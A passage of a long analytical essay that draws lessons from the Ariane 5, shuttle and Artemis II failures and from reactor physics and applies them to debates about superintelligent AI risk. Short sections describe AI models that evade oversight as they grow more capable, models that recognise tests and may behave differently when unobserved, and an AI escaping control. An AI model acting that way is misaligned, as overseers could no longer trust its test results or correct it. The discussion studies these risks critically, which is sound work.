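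Ariane 4's successful flights were evidence only about the horizontal speeds that Ariane 4 reached. A hundred more would have raised the engineers' confidence without testing the software's number conversion at higher speeds. Both rockets had the fault, but only Ariane 5 flew fast enough horizontally to trigger it. Giving the old flights less weight would not have found the fault either. To find it, someone would have had to ask what kept the converted number small on Ariane 4 and whether that still held on Ariane 5.

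The backup did not help because the engineers had designed it for random hardware failures, in which one unit breaks and the other keeps working. A software fault disables both, as the tsunami disabled several generators at Fukushima. The Board objected to the project's assumption that software is correct until shown to be at fault, and recommended assuming the opposite.

A ground test could have exposed the problem before the launch. Investigators later ran the inertial system's software on a computer with the rocket's actual flight path, and the software failed in the same way.

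## Challenger and Columbia: different technical causes, similar organisational failures

NASA lost the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia 17 years apart, through faults in different parts. Columbia's investigators concluded that the organisation had failed in much the same way both times.

### Two losses

On 28 January 1986 the shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing its crew of seven. The shuttle's two booster rockets were built in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments. When a booster ignited, the pressure inside bent the joint and opened a gap, which the rings had to fill within a fraction of a second. The air that morning was about 2°C, colder than at any earlier launch, and cold rubber springs back slowly. Hot gas escaped through a joint in the right-hand booster and burned into the large fuel tank beside it.

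Columbia took off on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds into the flight, a piece of insulating foam weighing less than a kilogram fell off the fuel tank and hit the front edge of the left wing. The crew spent two weeks in orbit. On 1 February, as Columbia re-entered the atmosphere, hot gas entered the damaged wing and destroyed it from the inside, and all seven astronauts died. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later fired a similar piece of foam at a wing panel and made a hole about 40 centimetres across.

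The physical causes of the two accidents had almost nothing in common. NASA redesigned the booster joint after 1986, and no joint failed in the 110 shuttle flights that followed, but the redesign could not have prevented the damage to Columbia's wing.

### The Board's argument

The Board's report of August 2003 gave as much weight to the organisational causes as to the foam. Its comparison with Challenger drew on the work of the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who had published a long study of the 1986 launch decision in 1996 and later joined the Board's staff. Vaughan explains in *System Effects* that the Board looked for both similarities and differences between the accidents and found few differences. She thinks its statement of organisational causes fits Challenger equally well, except for one item about an informal chain of command.

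Vaughan's best-known idea is the normalization of deviance, which means coming to accept a departure from the design as normal because it has not yet caused a disaster. The booster's designers had not meant hot gas to damage the O-rings, but engineers found an eroded ring after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, and more after later flights. NASA's rules also prohibited the fuel tank from shedding debris that could harm the shuttle, but foam came off on most of the flights for which NASA had pictures. In October 2002, a piece of foam dented a booster after breaking off the same part of the tank as the piece that later struck Columbia. NASA launched twice more before its engineers had finished investigating the cause, and the second of those launches was Columbia's.

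Vaughan argues that each decision made sense to the people who took it, though it looks reckless now. After a flight with damage, the next shuttle often came back with little or none, so engineers thought they had solved the problem. Sometimes the damage was worse than they had come to expect, but the circumstances seemed too unusual to recur. In January 1985, for example, gas got past an O-ring after some exceptionally cold nights in Florida, and most engineers did not expect such cold again soon. (Soviet designers similarly did not expect the conditions in which their control rods would be dangerous.) When damage appeared on flight after flight, engineers began to see it as a sign that the shuttle was working as predicted.

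The Board also blamed pressure to keep to the schedule. NASA had won approval for the shuttle by promising Congress that it would more or less pay for itself, which required a launch rate that the agency never reached. Vaughan (2024), in *System Effects, Failure, and Repair*, writes that before Challenger the obstacle to fixing hardware was the schedule rather than money. NASA stopped flights for clear dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine, but not for damage that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. In 2003 managers were working towards a fixed date, 19 February 2004, for launching a section of the International Space Station, and some had a screensaver that counted down to it. The evidence that schedule pressure affected decisions is better for Columbia, because the Board connected it to particular decisions about the foam, while the Presidential Commission that investigated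 Challenger described the pressure without tracing its effects so closely.

The Board found that managers had asked engineers to prove that a flight was dangerous, when they should have asked for proof that it was safe. On the evening before Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended waiting for warmer weather. NASA managers challenged the data, and Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the Presidential Commission that it had been up to them to prove beyond doubt that the launch was unsafe. In 2003, engineers studying the foam strike asked for pictures of Columbia in orbit. Managers first wanted them to show that the pictures were essential, and NASA dropped the request when the engineers could hardly do so without knowing how badly the foam had damaged the wing.

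This is probably the best documented of the parallels. Thiokol's charts and the emails about Columbia were written before the accidents, so hindsight cannot have shaped them, although it may have shaped what people said afterwards.

Vaughan also explains why NASA's safety staff did not step in. Everyone knew about the O-rings and the foam, but senior officials and safety officers depended on the project engineers to tell them how serious the problems were. She calls this structural secrecy, because the organisation's structure hid the danger even though no individual was hiding anything.

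### What happened to the reforms of 1986

The Presidential Commission had recommended many changes, and NASA made most of them. Vaughan, citing the Board, describes how several fell short or wore away:

| Change after Challenger | State by 2003 |
|---|---|
| A safety office at headquarters with its own funds and authority over all safety staff | NASA created the office without that authority. Each space centre kept its own safety staff, who depended for money on the activities they were checking. |
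| More safety staff | Budget cuts reversed the increase, and contractors took over more of the work. |
| Better records of faults, so that engineers could spot trends | The analysis deteriorated as people left. |
| A promise to treat the shuttle as experimental | Safe flights revived the belief that it was a routine vehicle. |
| A launch rate that matched NASA's resources | The space station added deadlines while budgets shrank. |

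NASA also moved control of the shuttle programme from Houston to its headquarters after Challenger, then moved it back in 1996. The Board held the White House and Congress partly responsible for the Columbia accident because they set NASA's budget.

Before the Board reported, many people at NASA thought that Columbia had no parallel with Challenger because the agency had changed so much since 1986. This was an example of what Cook and Woods call "distancing through differencing", although here people were distancing themselves from their own organisation's past. NASA had changed a great deal, but it had not made its safety staff independent, which was the change most likely to have exposed the foam problem.

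### Objections and comparisons

In the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow objected that Vaughan attributed too much to culture and too little to power. On the night before Challenger's launch, engineers who had not come to see the cold as normal advised against flying, and their managers overruled them. The objection is strong for that night but weaker for the preceding years, when engineers themselves had repeatedly judged the eroded seals safe to fly. Vaughan gives power more attention in her later work, where she criticizes the Presidential Commission for leaving out managers' power over engineers and credits the Board with including it.

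In *Assessing NASA's Safety Culture* (2008), Arjen Boin and Paul Schulman criticised the Board for measuring NASA against "high-reliability organisations", which run dangerous technology for years with very few accidents. They argued that NASA had never been such an organisation in human spaceflight and could not become one. Wilkinson and Rycraft's *Improving organisational learning*, a review based on research for the British nuclear company Magnox, also reports doubts about how much research supports the concept. This criticism mainly affects the Board's remedy, because NASA could have repeated its mistakes whether or not it could become a high-reliability organisation.

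Some NASA staff complained that the Board had condemned the whole agency's culture, including parts that worked well. According to Vaughan, who attended meetings with NASA's leaders, they also did not know how to change a culture. They hired a consultancy and asked for results within six months. The consultancy produced a survey, which 40% of staff answered. Engineers can redesign a joint from a description of how it failed, but a recommendation to "change the culture" does not specify what to change in the same way.

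The Board's argument is also open to doubt because investigators already knew that O-rings and foam had destroyed the shuttles when they began to trace the history of each problem. Vaughan herself points out that many parts of the shuttle did not work as expected on every mission, so neither problem stood out at the time. In 2003, by the Board's count, NASA had waivers for 3,233 of the 4,222 items whose failure could destroy a shuttle. A formal waiver is different from gradually getting used to damage, but the count gives a rough idea of how many risks NASA accepted without a disaster. If almost any part of the shuttle had a history of accepted problems, finding such a history behind an accident does little to explain the accident.

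Wilkinson and Rycraft describe a related circular argument. People cite a major accident as evidence that an organisation failed to learn, and then cite that failure as a cause of the accident. They consider this a description rather than an explanation.

Vaughan can partly answer the charge of hindsight, because she published her account of the normalization of deviance seven years before the Columbia accident. She did not predict that foam would destroy a shuttle, but she could not have fitted her theory to an accident that had not yet happened. However, the Board's findings were not an independent test of her theory, because she worked for the Board.

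Studies of disasters usually lack a control group, but Vaughan's 2024 article offers a partial one by comparing NASA with American air traffic control. Both are government services that work to tight deadlines and have been short of money for decades. Air traffic control also lost most of its controllers in 1981, when President Reagan fired those on strike, yet it stayed largely safe. Scarce money and tight deadlines are therefore not enough to cause repeated catastrophes.

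Technology may explain the difference in safety between air traffic control and the shuttle programme as much as organisation does, because airliners are standardised and the shuttle was experimental. Vaughan also chose air traffic control for its good safety record, which has since worsened. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people.

The Board's findings are probably more useful as questions to ask before an accident than as a forecast. The questions are whether an organisation is operating equipment with damage that the design forbids, who pays the safety staff, and which side has to prove its case. The answers can show where a warning might get lost, but they do not provide an accident rate.

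### Pipeline engineers and an air collision

Organisational lessons from one industry are useful in another only if people there can recognise them. Jan Hayes and Sarah Maslen studied this using an aviation accident. On 1 July 2002 a Russian airliner and a cargo jet collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. One controller was covering two workstations, and maintenance had disabled part of his warning system and his telephone lines. He told the Russian crew to descend while their aircraft's automatic system was telling them to climb. They obeyed him, and the cargo jet also descended, following its own automatic system.

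In workshops for *Finding the parallels* (2020), Hayes and Maslen showed 43 gas pipeline engineers a video about the collision and had them discuss it at length in small groups. The engineers readily connected it with their own industry, often through general safety principles or other disasters they knew. They drew lessons consistent with those of aviation experts, but focused on the ones that mattered for their own work and did not cover every cause. Hayes and Maslen conclude that engineers can learn directly from the story of an accident, without anyone first analysing its abstract causes.

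The engineers attended a workshop to discuss this accident, so the study does not show that they would have thought of it unprompted. In Gentner's account, people usually fail at that step. The engineers' agreement with aviation experts shows that they understood the collision, but it does not show that pipelines have the same weaknesses.

A good discussion also doesn't show that any pipeline became safer. Wilkinson and Rycraft favour the sociologist Andrew Hopkins's stricter definition of learning, in which an organisation has learned from an incident only if it changes something in response, such as its structure, procedures or spending. But they also report evidence that active training works better than passive training for dangerous jobs, so workshops like these seem a sensible way to start.

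### The Artemis II heat shield

In early 2026, former NASA staff used Challenger and Columbia to argue against an upcoming flight. Their case included a physical prediction, which the flight would test.

The earlier flight, Artemis I, sent an uncrewed Orion capsule around the Moon and brought it back in December 2022. Orion's heat shield is a dish 5 metres across, made of 186 blocks of Avcoat, a material that chars and wears away as it absorbs heat. The Apollo capsules also used Avcoat, but in a honeycomb of more than 360,000 small cells. On Artemis I, pieces of the charred layer broke off in about 100 places. According to NASA, the cabin stayed at a comfortable temperature and a crew would have been safe.

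NASA attributed the cracking to trapped gas. Hot Avcoat gives off gas, which normally escapes through the porous char on its surface. Orion dipped into the atmosphere, skipped back out and then re-entered. Between the two dips, the heating was too weak to form char quickly, but the material was still hot enough to produce gas, and the pressure cracked it. Ground tests before the flight missed the danger of weaker heating because they used stronger heating than the flight's, which formed porous char and let the gas escape.

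After Artemis I, NASA ran 121 tests and reproduced the cracking. It also found that a few patches of Avcoat that had been porous from the start had not cracked during the flight. This is good evidence for the explanation, because those patches went through the same flight as the rest of the shield.

The capsule for Artemis II already had a shield of the same design. Replacing it would have delayed the mission significantly, according to Scientific American's *NASA’s Artemis II moon mission engulfed by debate*. NASA kept the shield and changed the return path so that the heating would be more intense but shorter. A review team under Paul Hill, a former shuttle flight director, agreed with NASA about the cause. Hill had expected to tell the engineers that their solution would never work, but they persuaded him, as he recalls in The Planetary Society's *What's keeping the Artemis astronauts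 safe?* In January 2026 NASA's new administrator, Jared Isaacman, spent half a day going over the findings with outside experts and declared "full confidence" in the shield, as Berger (2026) reported in *Is Orion’s heat shield really safe?*

Charles Camarda, an engineer and former astronaut who flew on the first shuttle mission after Columbia, attended that meeting and was appalled. His *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns* (Camarda, 2026) mainly compares the models that engineers used in each case. Before Challenger, their model of O-ring erosion left out how the joint opened under pressure. During Columbia's last flight, they estimated the damage with a tool based on much smaller pieces of foam. For Artemis II, their tool predicted whether a crack would start in a small flat sample, but not whether it would grow and break off a chunk of a large curved shield. Each time, Camarda writes, people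 presented a rough screening tool as a conservative estimate of the risk.

He also pointed to a 2019 ground test, in which Avcoat had cracked and shed pieces, as a possible precursor. He disputed the explanation too, because by his reading of NASA's data, 40 to 45% of the medium and large chunks had come off during the first period of heating, before the skip. He concluded that changing the path "would do little to prevent spallation" (the breaking-off of chunks). He thought the new shield was even more prone to spallation because its Avcoat was less porous than Artemis I's.

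Other specialists were divided. Futurism reported that Dan Rasky, a NASA veteran, compared flying with such a shield to standing "at the edge of the cliff on a foggy day". Danny Olivas, a former astronaut who had worked on the investigation, expected the shield to crack but thought NASA had done enough to make the risk acceptable. Ed Pope, a heat shield engineer, told Scientific American that the shield had between a 1 in 5 and a 1 in 50 chance of failing.

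The Board's findings about the shuttles apply only partly to Orion's heat shield. NASA had kept launching shuttles with eroded seals and loose foam, but after Artemis I it did not fly Orion again until it had found a cause for the damage and changed the flight. This was nearly the opposite of normalizing the damage, although dismissing the 2019 test may have done that. The finding about schedule pressure applies better, because NASA flew a crew on a shield whose design it had already decided to change for later missions.

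Accounts conflict over who had to prove what. Camarda says that Isaacman opened the January meeting by calling the decision final, that he himself was not allowed to present his case, and that NASA filled the review team with friends of the programme. Hill, who led that team, describes starting out as a sceptic. NASA blacked out most of the team's report, so outsiders cannot easily judge between the two accounts.

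Artemis II splashed down safely on 10 April 2026 with four astronauts on board. In October, NASA (2026) announced that further analysis had confirmed the heat shield performed as expected. The shield had nine spots of char loss, compared with 103 on Artemis I, according to EconoTimes' *NASA Says Artemis II Shield Had Tenfold Lower Char Loss* (2026). NASA attributed the improvement to the shorter return path. Its engineers were still analysing shield samples. NASA plans to use more porous Avcoat from Artemis III onwards.

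Camarda wrongly predicted that the new path would make little difference. If he had been right, the second shield, which was less porous, should have come back with at least as much damage as the first, but it had only about a tenth as much. One flight is fairly strong evidence on this point because NASA had predicted the improvement in advance and could inspect the whole shield. The two shields were not identical, so something else could explain some of the difference, but Camarda's own view of the second shield makes that harder to argue.

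The crew's safe return is much weaker evidence about the risk they took. Even on Pope's estimate, the mission had an 80 to 98% chance of ending without a shield failure. Suppose that before the flight someone thought the risk was equally likely to be 1 in 5 or 1 in 1,000. After one success, the probability that it was 1 in 5 falls only from 50% to about 44%. If the two possibilities were 1 in 50 and 1 in 1,000, the probability of the higher risk falls only to 49.5%.

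The flight is even weaker evidence of whether NASA still makes decisions as it did before the shuttle accidents. Shuttles came back safely 24 times before Challenger and another 87 times before Columbia's last flight, and for much of that time NASA had the faults that the Board described. An organisation with those faults will usually succeed. Treating the safe return as proof that NASA had decided well would repeat the reliance on past success that the Board listed among the causes of Columbia's loss. A disaster would not have settled the question either, because a careful organisation can also lose a spacecraft. The full review report and an account of what happened to NASA engineers who disagreed would be better evidence.

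## Reactor physics as an argument about superintelligent AI

Camarda compared one spacecraft with another, but Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the American non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, apply the lessons of nuclear reactors to a very different technology, AI. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that a superintelligence, an AI better than any human at almost every mental task, would kill everyone if developers built it with anything like today's methods.

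### What the reactor is meant to show

In Chapter 10 of their book, Yudkowsky and Soares compare alignment, the problem of giving an AI goals that people can safely live with, to space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security, three fields with little tolerance for mistakes. According to the summary of the reactor comparison in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a chain reaction amplifies itself, can grow faster than people can respond, and may leave little room for error. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the same of a superintelligence, because a fairly small change could let it escape control.

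*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, in the book's online supplement, describes the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built and ran without an accident in 1942 under the stands of a sports field at the University of Chicago. High school dropouts stacked the bricks, and there was no containment building. Yudkowsky and Soares think the pile was safe because Fermi had worked out the rules in advance: "Disaster was avoided by understanding, not by safety theater." They write that nobody can model AI even a fraction as well.

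Written out in full, the argument makes five claims:

- Some self-amplifying processes are useless below a threshold and destructive slightly above it.
- People can work safely near such a threshold only if they understand the process beforehand. Inspectors and rulebooks are no substitute.
- Superintelligent AI has a threshold of this kind.
- AI developers do not understand their systems well enough to approach it.
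- A failure beyond it would kill everyone, so there would be no second attempt.

Reactors are evidence for the claims about thresholds and understanding, since a single example can show that such processes exist, but all the claims about AI need other evidence. The book argues for those separately, mostly from how training shapes an AI's goals. In *Won’t AI differ from all the historical precedents?*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares write that analogies with AI "only apply in narrow ways", so it would be unfair to treat the reactor as their proof.

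Reactor physics comes closer to serving as an argument about superintelligent AI in an imagined dialogue about a nuclear pile built without anyone like Enrico Fermi. Salviati sees that the bricks warm each other and infers that the process reinforces itself and will probably explode if someone pushes it far enough. Simplicio answers that every such process reaches a limit. Salviati replies that a limit need not be low, since a bullet's speed is limited too. He is right, but the limit need not be high either, and in a reactor the design determines how high it is.

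### How Fermi knew where to stop

Fermi's own report, *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (1952), describes the measurements behind his understanding. His team had tested the materials in smaller piles that could not sustain a reaction, and used the results to estimate k, the average number of further fissions each fission causes. As the main pile grew, they left a piece of indium foil near its centre every night and measured its radioactivity the next morning.

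That reading, A, was hard to interpret by itself because most of its rise came in the last few layers. It was 42 counts a minute with 15 layers of bricks, 470 with 36, 1,940 with 47 and 12,400 with 54. The team had a better number to plot, R²/A, where R is the pile's effective radius. According to theory, it had to reach zero at the size where the reaction could sustain itself. It fell from 390 at 15 layers to 149 at 36, 52 at 47 and 9.5 at 54. Extending that trend to zero gave about the 56th layer, and the team stopped at the 57th.

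Their earlier predictions had been less accurate. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the American government's official account, reproduced by Atomic Archive, states that the pile reached its critical size at three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates required. Fermi concluded that the earlier experiments had underestimated k by 0.003 or 0.004. The gap in k between a controllable reactor and a runaway one is about 0.0065, so the error was roughly half that gap.

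The original plan was for a full sphere. If the crew had completed one as wide as the pile and then removed every neutron absorber, k would have been about 1.009, well past the margin. (This is a rough calculation from Fermi's dimensions, assuming that neutron loss from the surface falls with the square of the radius.) Fermi avoided this because he knew from theory what to measure and used daily measurements to correct his estimates before the errors became dangerous.

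With every absorber out of Fermi's pile, k was only about 1.0006, less than a tenth of the way from critical to prompt critical. Yudkowsky and Soares write that Fermi could have had the control rod pulled out further but knew better. No movement of the rod could have made the pile prompt critical, so the important decision was to stop adding bricks.

Yudkowsky and Soares also understate the precautions taken with the pile. Magnets held two weighted safety rods outside it and released them automatically if the neutron count rose too high. According to Fermi, this is how the first run ended. A history from OSTI, the US Department of Energy's scientific information office, adds that a physicist stood ready with an axe to cut the rope holding another emergency rod, and that three men waited above the pile to flood it with a cadmium solution. According to Atomic Archive's *Assembly for the Test*,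 the three men were there because the experiment was new and the team did not rely completely on mechanical rods. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that paperwork did not protect Chicago, since none of these precautions was paperwork, but Fermi's team prepared for being wrong even though it understood the pile unusually well.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that he could have been. They mention Castle Bravo, a 1954 American bomb test that was far more powerful than its designers expected because a form of lithium they had thought inert took part in the reaction. Reactor builders were also surprised in September 1944, when the first large reactor, at Hanford in Washington State, lost power within hours of starting. The cause was xenon-135, the neutron absorber that later built up in Chernobyl's core. Fermi's pile had run at too low a power to reveal it. Fortunately, the xenon slowed the reaction,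 and the builders had left room for the extra fuel needed to overcome it.

### The margin in numbers

The margin comes from the delayed neutrons. If k stays constant, this equation shows how fast the power grows:

ρ = ℓ/T + Σ βᵢ/(1 + λᵢT)

Here ρ is the reactivity, T is the time in which power grows 2.7-fold, and ℓ is the time from one generation of neutrons to the next. The delayed neutrons fall into six groups, each with its own share βᵢ and decay rate λᵢ. The shares add up to β, or 0.0065. As long as ρ is well below β, the delayed neutrons set the pace and ℓ hardly matters. Well above β, T shrinks to about ℓ/(ρ − β). For a water-cooled reactor, where ℓ is about a ten-thousandth of a second, the results are:

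| k | Time for power to double |
|---|---|
| 1.0006 (as in Fermi's pile) | 75 seconds |
| 1.001 | 40 seconds |
| 1.003 | 5 seconds |
| 1.006 | 0.3 seconds |
| 1.008 | 0.04 seconds |
| 1.013 | 0.01 seconds |

The top row agrees fairly well with Fermi, who reported a doubling about every minute with all the absorbers out. The generation time is longer in graphite, but at that level it makes almost no difference. The supplement gives a doubling time of two minutes for the first run, which lasted 28 minutes, so Fermi's team calmly watched 14 doublings, or a 16,000-fold increase.

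The margin is as narrow as Yudkowsky and Soares say. A person can control a reactor by hand when k is 1.003, but at 1.008 the power rises too fast for any person or motor to control. Their claim that a reactor taken 0.65% further "explodes" is not generally true. The table assumes that k stays constant as the power rises, but in a real core the heat changes k.

TRIGA reactors show how much that matters. General Atomics started up the first one in San Diego in 1958 and later built dozens for universities and laboratories. At many of them, operators deliberately go past the margin by using compressed air to shoot a control rod out of the core. The power jumps from almost nothing to 1,000 megawatts or more. A few hundredths of a second later, the reactor has shut itself down, before any safety rod could have moved far.

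This is possible because the fuel is an alloy of uranium with zirconium hydride, so much of the hydrogen that slows the neutrons is inside the fuel itself. When the fuel heats up, the hydrogen heats up at once and slows neutrons less well, so fewer of them cause fission. A rise of 100°C removes roughly one percentage point of reactivity. If the rod adds 1.7 points in a core where the delayed share is 0.7, the excess over that share is one point, and the power stops rising once the fuel has warmed by about 100°C. Fission continues as the power falls, and by the end of the pulse the fuel is about 200°C hotter than before, which it can easily withstand.

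Feedback of this kind has to be strong enough to counter the largest increase in reactivity that anyone can cause in the core. On 3 January 1961, at SL-1, a small US Army reactor in Idaho, someone lifted the central control rod much too far by hand. The core was water-moderated, and the power surge stopped itself, but it first vaporised part of the fuel and drove the water upwards so violently that all three men on duty died.

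We can therefore use the delayed-neutron share of 0.65% to work out when a reactor becomes too fast for its operators to control, but not whether it will then settle down, as a TRIGA does, or destroy itself, as Chernobyl's Unit 4 did.

### Looking for k in an AI system

Applying this to AI requires specifying what is multiplying. The most natural candidate is AI research done by AI. One could define k as the number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible. If k were above one, progress would sustain itself.

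The delayed neutrons would then correspond to slow steps that progress has to wait for, such as training runs that take weeks, chip manufacturing, or human review. As long as progress depended on these steps, developers would have time to react. The margin would be the share of progress that needs the slow steps. Stabilising feedback could come from a shortage of computing power, or from improvements becoming harder to find. Destabilising feedback could come from a model that gets better at evading oversight as it gets more capable.

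The comparison is coherent, but none of these quantities has an agreed value. Fermi could give k to four decimal places partly because one neutron is much like another. Improvements to AI differ in size and kind, and AI's contribution to them is hard to separate from that of money, chips and human researchers.

Researchers have good measurements of growth in AI capabilities. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, discussing the book online, put the increase at roughly fourfold a year. This measure resembles Fermi's foil reading more than his R²/A, because it shows growth but we have no theory for converting it into a distance from a threshold, or for telling whether a threshold exists.

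Most of the analogy is neutral in Hesse's sense, because we know the relevant features of the reactor but have not established whether AI shares them. The delayed-neutron margin therefore gives no reason to expect a narrow margin in AI, just as TRIGA gives no reason to expect that an AI would stabilise itself. Salviati also argues that people should worry more when scientists cannot agree where a threshold lies. This is good advice if there is independent evidence that a threshold exists, but the disagreement itself does not provide that evidence.

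### Safety built in or added afterwards

*From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025) uses reactor history to propose a different way of training language models. Developers currently train a model first to predict an enormous amount of text, which gives it most of its abilities, and only afterwards to behave well. The paper calls this second stage "lipstick on a pig" because people can often undo it with a clever prompt or a little further training.

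They propose instead to rewrite the text the model learns from, so that it learns values and skills together from the start. All of it would be written from one person's point of view. The model would read *Moby Dick* as the experience of someone reading it rather than as bare text, and it might learn about forestry from a kind grandfather who also talks about looking after the land. Simple lessons would come before hard moral dilemmas. They hope that a model trained this way could not easily use its skills against its values.

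The paper ends with a short history of reactors. In its account, the first designers concentrated on getting energy from fission at all, and their designs had inherent weaknesses. Engineers added safety devices to control these weaknesses, and the devices mostly worked until disasters such as Chernobyl. Engineers learned from those disasters that adding external safety devices to an unsafe design was not enough, which led to a great deal of research on reactors that were safe by design.

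Chernobyl increased interest in reactors that are safe because of their physics, but research on them had begun decades earlier. TRIGA's designers set out to make such a reactor in 1956, 30 years before the accident. The 1955 meltdown in Idaho had already led to the rule that reactivity should fall as power rises. In the early 1980s, Swedish engineers were working on PIUS, a power reactor meant to shut down and cool itself without pumps or operators. EBR-II shut itself down without a scram three weeks before the Chernobyl explosion.

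The description of the accident is also too simple. The design of Chernobyl's shutdown rods made them add reactivity, so they were not a sound external device that happened to fail. Engineers did not give up on added protection afterwards. The Soviet Union changed the RBMK's shutdown rods as well as its core. At Three Mile Island, the core melted despite good reactivity feedback, but the containment building kept most of the radioactive material in. Reactor history supports using built-in and added safety together. The dispute over Natrium shows a risk in relying on built-in safety, since TerraPower uses the core's expected stability to justify a weaker containment.

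Aydin and colleagues partly agree, since they write that their method could add one more layer to existing ones. The word "inherent" is the weaker part of their comparison. A TRIGA's feedback follows from the behaviour of hot hydrogen, and operators can measure it in the finished core. It is not yet known whether values learned early are inseparable from a model's skills, and the paper reports no experiment on this. An obvious test would be to train a raised model to do harm and measure how much ability it loses. If it becomes harmful and stays just as capable, its values were not built in the way a TRIGA's feedback is.

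### Objections to arguing this way

In 2024, before the book appeared, Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded the AI company Mechanize, objected to most analogies about AI risk. He thought they gave the false impression that a specific and credible model of AI lay behind them. He also thought people chose them for their mood. For example, someone who compares training an AI to raising a chimpanzee, which may attack its owner when it grows up, could as easily have picked a golden retriever. He accepted analogies for explaining an idea, but wanted people to persuade others with arguments about AI itself.

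Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, replied in the comments that it makes no sense to call a comparison good or bad without asking what point it supports. Physics textbooks compare electromagnetic fields with shaking strings, and readers accept this even though fields are not made of string. Future AI is like aliens in some ways and like pets in others. A critic should therefore show that the comparison misleads about the particular claim someone is using it to make.

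Byrnes's test is the better one, and it is close to Bartha's. By that test, the story of Fermi's pile is a good way to explain why a thick safety manual can't replace understanding how a machine works. Barnett's worry still applies to the 0.65% margin, because readers who see such a precise number in a book about AI may think someone has calculated one for AI.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu apply a similar criticism to the whole book. They complain that it offers parables instead of evidence, and that its theory makes no predictions testable on today's models. They also deny that developers will get only one try. They write that OpenAI made its language models far more controllable from GPT-1 to GPT-5 by releasing them, observing problems and fixing them. Their company, Mechanize, has a commercial interest in this view, but the improvement is real.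 However, it occurred in models that could not have taken over the world, unlike those the dispute is about.

Barak (2025), in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, points out that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss accidents in reactors and spacecraft but not the reactors that worked and the spacecraft that came back. If reactors are meant to show how hard such problems are, the successes should count too. Reactors have run for more than 20,000 reactor-years with three major accidents, so people did learn to manage a fast, self-amplifying process with a narrow margin, though they learned a good deal of it from the accidents.

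Barak notes that the omission makes sense if one failure ends everything, but he doubts that it would. He expects AI to improve continuously, with failures that grow in size and give researchers many chances to learn. The book's defenders replied in the comments that even with gradual progress, AI systems will at some point become able to take over. They argued that the methods that worked before that point must also work after it, when nobody can learn from a failure.

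Fermi's pile partly supports each side. It approached its threshold gradually, and measurements taken beforehand predicted very well where the threshold was, which is what Barak hopes for. But those predictions worked only because a theory connected the small pile with the large one. Without the theory, a smooth series of harmless piles would have been poor evidence about the next one.

This also weakens one of Kraus's replies. He observes that Yudkowsky and Soares answer doubts about their analogies with another analogy, a list of ways superintelligence is harder to manage than nuclear weapons. He suggests that one could just as well reply that nuclear weapons were developed from lethal explosives, whereas AI's predecessors are mostly harmless chat assistants. But Chicago Pile-1 was also developed from harmless heaps of bricks. Kraus is more convincing when he says that the book does not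 establish a clean break between AI that is safe to study and AI that is too powerful to stop.

### Systems that recognise a test

A reactor core behaves the same whether or not anyone is measuring it, so Fermi could trust his nightly foil measurements. Recent AI models often recognise that they are being tested, and sometimes say so in their written reasoning. This does not show that they would behave worse elsewhere, but it makes good behaviour in a test harder to interpret. Engineers testing AI have to consider faulty instruments, as reactor engineers do, but also the possibility that the instruments work perfectly and the system behaves differently when nobody is measuring it.

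In other ways AI is much easier to study than a reactor. Developers can copy a model exactly, run thousands of tests on the copies at once, and go back to an earlier version if something goes wrong. Engineers cannot rerun the night of the Unit 4 accident with 20 control rods inserted instead of eight. Yudkowsky and Soares add that engineers cannot choose the physics of a reactor, whereas people who really understood AI could choose a great deal about how it thinks. Retraining a model is also far cheaper than rebuilding a core, so developers need not leave a known fault in service for years, as happened with the RBMK.

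Copying also has a disadvantage. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that building one nuclear weapon does not let anyone deploy 100,000 of them a week later. A company can deploy that many copies of an AI model that quickly, and every copy will have the same faults. If the copies are supposed to check one another's work, they may all fail together, as Ariane 5's two identical computers did.

A thousand tests provide much more evidence than one if the model behaves in them as it would in use, but if it can tell the difference, the thousandth may add almost nothing, just as another Ariane 4 flight would have revealed little about Ariane 5. Researchers can make tests more realistic, monitor models in ordinary use, or look for signs of test recognition inside the model. Reactor engineers never needed an equivalent of the last method, so their history offers little guidance on how well it will work.

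## Lessons from accidents applied to AI companies and regulators

Lessons about organisations seem easier to apply to AI than lessons from reactor physics. An AI company has no reactivity to measure, but like NASA it has deadlines, contractors and managers who can overrule engineers. Organisational lessons are also easy to misapply, because a vague description of a troubled organisation fits almost any company.

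### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

After studying Three Mile Island, the sociologist Charles Perrow wrote *Normal Accidents* (1984), which sorts systems by two properties. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. At Three Mile Island, a stuck valve made the reactor appear to have too much water while it was losing water. Tight coupling means that one step follows another quickly, with little slack and few chances to stop. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so people can usually sort out a problem in one department before it harms another. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, so engineers know most of the ways it can fail.

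In a system that is both complex and tightly coupled, small faults will eventually combine in a way nobody foresaw and spread before anyone understands them. Perrow called such accidents normal because they come from the system's structure, even if they are rare. He thought extra safety devices could make matters worse by adding more interacting parts. He also thought no style of management could cope, because complexity requires people on the spot to be free to improvise, while tight coupling requires strict central control. He recommended giving up nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

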